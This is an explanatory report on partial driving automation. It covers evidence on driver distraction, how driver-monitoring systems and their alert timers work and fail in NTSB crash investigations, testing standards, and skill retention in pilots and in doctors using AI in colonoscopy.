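A driver's choice of when to use automation can create a difference in phone use that the system didn't cause. Suppose someone commutes for an hour, half of it on an easy motorway, and always spends six minutes of the easy half on the phone. If they use automation for that half, the recordings will show phone use for 20% of the time with the system on and none with it off, even though they would spend the same six minutes on the phone without it.

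Drivers use partial automation more in some conditions than in others. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a study of 47 vehicles, found that most use took place on motorways. Morando's *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* found that drivers' glances depended on the automation, but also on the light and whether they were following another car. Researchers have several ways to compare driving with and without automation more fairly, but each leaves some differences uncontrolled.

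| Compare driving with the system on to... | What this controls for | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All other driving | Very little | Road, traffic, trip and the driver's reasons |
| Driving where the system was available but off | Roads where the system can't work | Traffic and the driver's reasons |
| Matched clips of the same driver at the same time of day | Personality and routine as well | Why the driver switched it on this time |
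| The seconds before or after a switch | Driver, trip and road | Why the driver switched at that moment |
| Days when researchers told the driver to leave it off | The driver's choice of when to use it | Whether people behave naturally under instructions |

Only the last comparison deals with the choice itself. Strayer and colleagues used it in their commuting study and found that distraction rose similarly with and without the automation, which suggests that automation did not cause all of the increase.

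Matching can also remove the effect a researcher is looking for. Dunn and colleagues matched the owners' clips by speed, so their comparison can't reliably show whether automation makes people drive faster. They found less speeding with the systems on. Klauer and colleagues used recordings from the same group of owners without matching by speed, and found that owners drove 2.7 mph faster relative to the limit with the systems on. (Some of that gap may come from easier traffic.)

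### From distraction to crashes

In the Virginia recordings, greater distraction did not coincide with a higher rate of crashes and near-crashes. The owners were more distracted with the systems on, but had crashes and near-crashes at similar rates with any of the systems on (0.23 per 1,000 minutes) and off (0.20). Among the borrowers, who were less distracted with the systems on, the rate was twice as high with them on (0.20, compared with 0.10), a statistically significant difference.

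These rates can't settle the question because they rest on 201 events, nearly all of them near-crashes, and because the minutes with the systems off include driving on roads where the systems were unavailable. A more direct test is whether drivers were distracted more often before these events than in ordinary driving. With any system on, owners were doing something else in 14 of 45 events (31%), well below the 46% to 58% in their clips of ordinary driving. Borrowers, also with a system on, were doing something else in 17 of 24 events (71%), a little above the 60% to 63% in theirs, but the number of events is small for both groups.

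More distraction might not lead to more crashes, because a glance at the radio is less dangerous if the car is holding its lane and its distance. Owners spent 56% more time looking off the road with both systems on. If the risk is proportional to that time, automation offsets the increase when it makes each second of looking away about 36% less dangerous, since 1 ÷ 1.56 is about 0.64. Nobody has measured that reduction well. It is also an average, so a car that fails silently while the driver is looking down may still offer no protection in that second.

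The more reassuring findings also have a selection problem. Dunn and colleagues cite early MIT results in which Tesla drivers anticipated tricky situations or responded to them immediately. But these situations all ended with the driver switching off Autopilot, so the results would exclude any case in which the driver did nothing.

According to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, the IIHS sees no safety benefit in its data from adaptive cruise control with lane centring, even though these systems ought to prevent some crashes. Extra distraction could be offsetting a real benefit, or the benefit may be small to begin with. Attention data can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that drivers often fail to supervise, which is reason enough to doubt a safety case that assumes they will.

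### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of these cars are now old, and many newer ones have cameras that track the driver's eyes. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) still found the same pattern for secondary tasks in the broadest recent analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*. They combined four naturalistic datasets, covering drivers with and without experience of partial automation and drivers of cars without it. Secondary tasks were more frequent, and took up more of the driving time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. Drivers without experience of it also spent longer on tasks on the centre console or instrument panel than experienced drivers did. New users may therefore look away for longer because the controls are unfamiliar, not because they trust the automation.

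There is less evidence on drowsiness. Dunn and colleagues classed a driver as drowsy if their eyes were closed in more than 12% of the video frames in a minute. They found signs of drowsiness in 0.6% of the owners' trips and in 5.4% of the borrowers' clips with both systems on. If drivers became sleepier as they got used to automation, we would expect the opposite pattern, but the owners may have made shorter trips or driven more by day.

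A larger study now under way, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), will use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. The researchers will compare driving with the system on to driving with it available but off, and examine the role of distraction and drowsiness in crashes and near-crashes. They also hope to learn whether drivers switch the system on because they plan to do something else or are getting tired. The foundation doesn't appear to have published results yet. The results will matter to a growing group of drivers, because Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers' preferences had shifted towards partial automation.

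### A checklist for reading a field study

1. Find the model year and software version, and whether the car centred itself continuously or only steered back at the lane line.
2. Find the hours of driving with the system on, after exclusions, and multiply them by the reported percentage. If a headline rests on a few minutes of behaviour, treat its size as unknown.
3. Check what counts as distraction. Mirror checks, holding a phone and typing on one should be separate.
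4. For any "times as likely", look for what the researchers compared and for the confidence interval.
5. Make sure that the driver could have used the system during the "off" periods.
6. Ask who decided when the system was on. If the drivers did, the difference may reflect their plans as well as the system's effect.
7. Look for familiarity in hours of use, and check that the same people appear in the early and late periods.
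8. Check which video the researchers left out. *Rinse and repeat* excluded footage that was too dark to code, so it says little about driving at night.
9. Don't accept fewer warnings as proof of attention, because the IIHS found that Tesla drivers learned to time their responses to the reminders.
10. See whether the researchers measured how drivers responded to hazards. If they measured only where drivers looked, the study can't supply a miss rate or a crash rate.

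## Designing and checking driver monitoring

A driver monitoring system tracks the driver's hands and gaze, much as the field studies did, but it has to act on what it detects within seconds. Anyone approving a system needs to know what its sensor detects, how long it waits before an alert, and what the driver must do to stop the alert.

### Sensing hands and eyes

The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver twists the steering wheel. Hands resting still on the wheel produce almost no twist, so a driver who is holding the wheel as instructed can still get a warning. A weight hung on one side of the rim can register as a hand. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) gives an extreme case. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip that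 ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and the sensor detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. Some newer wheels sense touch instead, but no wheel sensor shows where the driver is looking.

A driver-facing camera films the face, usually in infrared so that it works at night, and software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the centre screen. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the system counts drivers as attentive only when they look at the windscreen. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windscreen, so the system can confuse the bottom of the windscreen with the top of the dashboard. Testers also distinguish "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, which software that tracks only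 the head misses because only the eyes move.

Some cameras also detect drowsiness from the driver's eyelids, but the Mach-E's did not. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it works only while the driver steers by hand. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) note in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for a British government agency, that European rules on drowsiness warnings accept steering-based systems. An approver should therefore ask whether drowsiness detection still works when the car is steering. Suppliers told the reviewers that cameras now work better when drivers have sunglasses, beards or masks, though it is still hard to make one that works for every driver.

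### How the alert timer runs

The Mach-E's partial automation system, BlueCruise, runs through these steps when the driver looks away:

1. The gaze leaves the windscreen, and a five-second count begins.
2. At five seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel. A chime sounds too, unless the driver is already looking at the panel, in which case it follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a signal the driver can feel.
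4. The car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

A look at the windscreen lasting 0.2 seconds normally resets the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without getting an alert. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time, and at 70 mph the car would cover about 150 metres each time the driver looked away.

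Tesla's Autopilot in the 2020 Model 3 used a similar sequence when it did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. It first showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, then gave louder and more urgent alerts. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

### Drivers who learned the timing

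IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough for the torque sensor to detect.

Drivers usually responded to a warning within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

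Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner once the alert had stopped. A company that logged only escalations would wrongly think its drivers had become more careful.

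Drivers did respond to the reminders, and the study's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, considers escalating alerts very effective at changing behaviour. But drivers learned only to nudge the wheel, because that was all the sensor could measure. The percentages are rough because the study had 14 drivers, one of whom caused most of the lockouts. A carmaker could still treat the same pattern in its own logs as a warning sign: more first reminders, fewer escalations, and less time from the end of one reminder to the next lapse.

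### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found that in 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The agency's closing report, from April 2024, counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It concluded that Tesla's monitoring was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

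Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all those with Autopilot that it had sold in the United States. The remedy, a software update, made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering outside motorways and similar roads, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly ignored the alerts.

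When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. That inquiry was still open in 2025, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result since.

The study of new Tesla drivers suggests that the carmaker should judge a remedy like this one by measuring how long drivers keep their eyes on the road after an alert, and whether that time shrinks over the following weeks. Faster responses to alerts are weak evidence that the remedy works, because drivers learn to respond faster anyway.

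### San Antonio: a look back of 0.2 seconds

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver assistance system, hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment. This may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB couldn't establish the reason. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Shortly before the crash, another driver had approached the Honda and changed lanes in time to avoid it.

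The Ford's driver, who showed no signs of intoxication, was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The car alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. His gaze in the last five seconds went like this:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
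| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and each glance reset the timer. The system gave no alert and rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. (One passage in the NTSB report gives his total time looking at the road as 0.4 seconds, but the listed glances add up to 1.0.) He did not brake or steer. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

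### Scoring the San Antonio glances

The same glances can be scored under other rules. The car recorded his gaze in detail only for the last five seconds, so this comparison assumes, in his favour, that he watched the road the rest of the time, except during the long looks that set off the two alerts. Each of those looks lasted five or eight seconds, so some of the times below are ranges.

| Rule | Alert for the second long look | In the last five seconds |
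|---|---|---|
| One look of 5 seconds (Ford) | 8 seconds before impact | None |
| One look of 3 seconds | 10 to 13 seconds before | None |
| 10 seconds away in any 30, reset by a 2-second look at the road | None | None, as the count reaches only 4 |
| 10 seconds away in any 30, no reset | 8 to 14 seconds before | At or over the limit until impact |
| A 2-second budget | 11 to 14 seconds before | 2.3 seconds before impact |

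Even a two-second limit on single looks would not have caught the final pattern, because the driver's longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds. Adding up the time spent looking away helps only if a look at the road doesn't reset the total too easily. If the reset takes two seconds of looking at the road, the result depends on the three seconds after the second alert, for which there is no detailed record. If he only glanced up before going back to the screen, his earlier time away would have carried over, and the rule might have alerted him again.

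The budget rule comes from AttenD, an algorithm by the Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström. The driver starts with a budget of two seconds, which drains while they look away. It refills at the same rate while they look at the road, after a delay of a tenth of a second. The first look at the screen leaves 0.6 seconds, the glance up restores 0.3, and the remaining 0.9 runs out during the second look. An alert at that point, 2.3 seconds before impact, would have come too late for the driver to stop from that speed.

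NTSB calculates that the driver was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That seems to be more than the record proves, because most of the look that led to the first alert happened before those 30 seconds began. Without that earlier part, the total is at least 10 to 13 seconds, which is still enough to reach a ten-second limit.

The alert eight seconds before impact matters as much as the lack of any alert after it. A driver with a median takeover time needs about 4.8 seconds of travel to stop from 74 mph, so the alert came early enough for a typical driver to stop. But three seconds after it, the driver who received it was looking at the screen again. A better way of adding up glances might not have saved the Honda's driver unless the assisted car had also responded more firmly to a person who had needed two alerts in 21 seconds, such as by slowing down or ending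 hands-free driving.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise was doing 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped in the left lane, apparently to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver, aged 23, had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though it isn't clear when.

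The car alerted the driver once, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward, with her left hand around a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E. When the test driver looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classed him as looking at the instruments. When he held a phone in front of him and looked at it, the system classed him as looking through the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't detect anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

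The test shows that the driver could have used a phone without getting an alert, but it doesn't prove that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone. Alcohol can also explain why someone would look straight ahead and do nothing, and the Mach-E's monitor was not designed to detect impairment. Congress ordered a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving, but NHTSA has missed that deadline.

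Speed also reduced the time available to see the stopped Hyundai. The road's curve and crest limited a clear view of it to about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph, and a car that swerved out of the way may have hidden it for part of that time. The Ford had a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit, but BlueCruise works without this feature, and drivers can set the feature to allow 20 mph over the limit. NTSB named the weak integration of the two systems as a contributing cause.

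### Why the emergency braking did not act

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not apply the brakes in either. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system first registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact. It gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether the driver received it. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this kind of information did not record the crash.

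Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to identify a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it at night and at high speed. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control is also designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because at long range it might misidentify a sign or a bridge as a car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual doesn't mention that limit. At the speeds of both crashes, then, the driver's attention was in practice the only protection against hitting a stopped car, and the monitor was the only safeguard against inattention.

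The US standard FMVSS 127 will apply to most new cars from September 2029. Emergency braking will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness. Between 62 and 90 mph, it only has to activate, and the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car.

NTSB estimated what this could have meant in San Antonio. A car that brakes at 1 g, about the limit on a dry road, has to start 146 feet away to stop from 62 mph. If the Ford had begun braking at that distance from 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer, because equal braking over an equal distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed:

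impact speed = √(74² − 62²) ≈ 40 mph

According to a study that NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. The estimate assumes that a car built to pass the test at 62 mph would detect the Honda just as early and brake just as hard at 74 mph, which the standard doesn't require. In Philadelphia, a car at the 45 mph limit would have had to avoid the Hyundai altogether.

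### What the standards require

Ford learned of both crashes only weeks after they happened. In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the driver monitors in its new cars so that they add up short looks away, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object held in the same line of sight, and time their alerts to keep looks away short. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. NTSB can only make recommendations, and the US does not yet require driver monitoring.

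Other jurisdictions have moved faster. Deans and colleagues describe two sets of binding rules: a European Union regulation on distraction warnings and UN Regulation 171, which covers partial automation. Euro NCAP, a European body that gives new cars star ratings, sets more detailed requirements in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026).

| Scheme | Status | What it asks of the monitor |
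|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding for partial automation in countries that apply it | Check that the driver is engaged, prompt one who looks away for about 5 seconds, escalate, and stop the car if nobody responds |
| EU distraction warning | Binding for all new cars since July 2026, with automation on or off | Warn after 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary rating | Warn after one look away of 3 to 4 seconds, after 10 seconds away within 30, and for phone use |
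| IIHS | Voluntary US rating | Track eyes and head accurately, detect a phone-sized object in the hand, and resist tricks such as a weight on the wheel |
| US federal rules | No requirement | Nothing, though voluntary guidelines advise makers of in-car devices to keep each glance under 2 seconds |

By these measures, the Mach-E's five-second limit would have been acceptable under the UN regulation but too slow for Euro NCAP. Comparison with rival cars can also make a system look better than it is. NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, but in March 2024 IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems it graded "poor".

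Euro NCAP has the most demanding tests of the group. Carmakers can now earn 25 points for driver monitoring, according to Auto Express, compared with the two they used to earn for distraction and drowsiness alerts. Three details of the rules still leave gaps that an approver should check.

One detail to check is the reset, the look at the road that returns the count of short looks away to zero. The October 2025 version, as NTSB describes it, required that look to last two seconds. The July 2026 version requires a look long enough for the driver to take in the situation fully, and the accompanying *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has laboratories test with the reset time that the carmaker declares. As the San Antonio glances show, a cumulative rule can't work well without a good reset, so the approver should ask for the declared time.

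The protocol may also leave a gap in the phone positions it tests. It covers phones on the knee, in the lap, on the dashboard, and on the left and right of the upper steering wheel. For a phone held up against the windscreen, it excludes the central part of the driver's view. A phone at 12 o'clock, directly in front of the road, therefore seems to fall outside the test, so a car could earn every phone point without detecting one there. Investigators think the Philadelphia driver held her phone close to that position.

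The protocol also lets some cars silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This applies only if the car also responds in another way, by making its emergency braking or lane keeping react earlier while the driver is looking away. That is a sensible way to protect someone without nagging them, and for mirror checks it is the only response that earns points. But it protects the driver only from hazards that the car can detect. Neither Ford recognised the stopped car in time, so earlier braking would probably have done little in these crashes. (A separate Euro NCAP protocol grades monitoring during assisted driving, and a car that offers such a system must score at least half marks there to earn monitoring points.)

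### Testing a monitor

A Euro NCAP laboratory starts with the carmaker's file on how the system works and what it can detect. Test drivers then make spot checks on a track at 20 to 80 km/h. Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the claimed gaze locations, and the driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that may partly cover the face. To test detection of long distraction, the driver watches the road for four seconds, then looks at the chosen spot and waits for the warning, which must come within about 0.2 seconds of its declared time. The system must also work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones and in near darkness. If very dark sunglasses stop it from working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds.

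These checks show whether the system does what its maker says, but not what drivers will learn to do after a month, because the test driver is following a script. Someone approving a monitor for partial automation should add at least two more tests. The first is to replay the San Antonio glances for a full minute and see whether the car ever issues an alert. The second is to lend the car to ordinary drivers for several weeks and track their eyes after each alert, as in the Tesla study.

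### False alerts and drivers who switch off

A stricter monitor interrupts more people who are driving properly. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that watches the driver whether or not any automation is on. Among those who used the monitoring system, 97% had received a distraction alert in the past 30 days, and 28% ten or more.

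Many of the drivers felt that some alerts were false. When asked what they had been doing at the time, 52% said changing lanes. Their complaint is fair, because changing lanes safely requires looking away from the road ahead. But 37% said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, as the San Antonio driver was, and those alerts were correct. A carmaker that loosened its timer until such complaints stopped would remove alerts that drivers need. Explaining which behaviour triggers an alert would be a safer response.

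Drowsiness alerts had a worse record. Of the owners who had received one, 81% said they had got an alert when they weren't drowsy, and 12% when they were about to fall asleep. If those answers are accurate, the alerts may still be worthwhile, because a needless alert does little harm compared with a driver falling asleep.

Of the owners surveyed, 87% drove with the system on most or all of the time, and 70% wanted it in their next car. Only 4% had switched it off in their personal settings, mainly because of too many alerts and annoyance. These few may matter more than their number suggests, since people who get the most alerts probably need them most. The survey is a poor guide to how many drivers switch the system off, because only 1.7% of the owners invited completed it, most respondents were men over 60, and Subaru helped to design it. Carmakers can get a better figure from data from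 their own cars.

Default settings help keep driver monitoring on. Euro NCAP requires the monitor to come on at the start of every journey and doesn't let drivers turn it off with a single button press. Its testers also note irrelevant alerts on public roads, and it can withhold points from a system that drivers would find seriously unacceptable. With partial automation, a simpler solution is to make the automation depend on the monitor. BlueCruise keeps running only if the camera detects that the driver is looking at the road, so a driver who is tired of the alerts has to steer.

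### What a camera cannot detect

A driver can look straight at the road while thinking about something else. Trent Victor, Joanne Harbluk and Johan Engström found in 2005 that drivers doing a demanding listening task concentrated their gaze more on the centre of the road. A monitor that measures only how long a driver looks through the windscreen would therefore rate such a driver as more attentive than usual, even though they may be checking their mirrors less. A monitor could treat an unusually fixed gaze as a sign of distraction, but an attentive driver on an empty motorway also has little reason to look elsewhere.

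No gaze timer would have helped the drivers on the Swedish test track who looked at the object and still hit it. Carmakers can reduce that risk only through parts of the design other than driver monitoring, for example by letting the driver share the steering or by limiting the automation to speeds at which the emergency braking can stop for a stationary car.

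## Keeping the operator's skills in use

A person who watches a machine closely may still be unable to do its job when it stops. Bainbridge predicted that people who only watch would lose their skills. Later studies of pilots and doctors suggest that some skills last much better than others, and that the type of practice matters as well as the amount.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

Flying by instruments, without relying on the view outside, takes hand skills and thinking skills. The hand skills are scanning the dials and moving the controls to hold a height, speed and course. The thinking skills include knowing where the aircraft is, remembering what to do next and recognising a faulty instrument.

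In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' well-learned hand skills had faded little, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers.

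Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. To test hand skills, they compared flying on autopilot with flying by hand, with and without a flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer). To test thinking skills, they had pilots navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer and its map. They also staged three instrument failures after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. A copilot carried out the pilots' orders but gave no advice.

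| Skill | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Hand (arrival, no flight director) | Off course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hand (arrival, no flight director) | More than 300 feet off the assigned height | 5 of 48 |
| Hand (arrival, no flight director) | More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| Thinking (navigation) | Did not set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Thinking (navigation) | Misplaced the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
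| Thinking (navigation) | Flew the wrong heading after breaking it off | 6 of 16 |
| Thinking (faulty altimeter) | Followed it away from the assigned height | 12 of 16 |
| Thinking (faulty airspeed) | Followed it until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot navigated the whole route without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they didn't check the chart and work out what came next. Nearly all of them also noticed each instrument failure, but five never compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude.

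The study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody tested them before they began flying automated aircraft. Differences in practice may also explain part of the gap, since eleven of the 16 flew by hand with a flight director at least sometimes, but none practised navigating by beacons. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that thinking skills fade faster, because its pilots stopped practising both kinds of skill.

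Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were on something else 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). One explanation is that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. Another is that people whose minds wander may make more mistakes during the test. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

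### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting.

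| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the copilot flying keeps pulling up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
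| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the stall warning.

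The accident is therefore weak evidence that pilots forget skills they once had, because these copilots had never practised some of what they needed, though BEA found that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. Both copilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, so an airline that only counted completed exercises would have thought them prepared. But they knew the scenario in advance, and in simulator sessions the fault could appear as a simple disagreement between instruments, without the burst of warnings and messages that the crew faced that night.

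Flying hours can be just as misleading. The copilot at the controls had logged 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only two take-offs and one landing.

Faults in the aircraft's design contributed to the accident, as did poor practice. The crew got no message that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back, which may have made the crew think their actions were right. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed was very low, then sounded again after the pilot lowered the nose.

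### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on certain days.

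Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The reason for the examination is harder to adjust for because it was unknown for 37% of patients.

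The doctors' workload is a bigger problem. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The study included 1,382 examinations from the second period, counting those done with AI, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In a review, Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation and calls the finding an early signal.

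The examinations done with AI give another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall in unaided detection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, which was also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. If AI helps and the patients were comparable, the rate should have risen. Either the software helped little at these centres, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the patients differed, some of the fall in unaided detection was unrelated to the doctors' skill.

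Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made them less motivated and focused when they worked without it. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and more practice might not fix it.

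### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

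| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. The odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the original odds for the experienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 times for the inexperienced doctors (0.79 to 1.34). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside both intervals, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely for these doctors, though a smaller one is possible.

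Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years of the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

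*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on 4,712 patients at one Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Unaided detection didn't decline over three years of continued AI use. This setting is closer to the Polish one, and the result counts against a general effect, but the doctors could also have gained experience over those years, which could have hidden a decline. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time With Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors improved at a related task, judging what type of polyp the camera shows.

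### Practice on the job and in the simulator

Pilots' manual flying skills seem to depend on practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 airline pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing using the basic instruments. Their level of practice and training significantly affected how well they flew. The groups differed in both practice and training, so the study doesn't show how many landings a month are enough.

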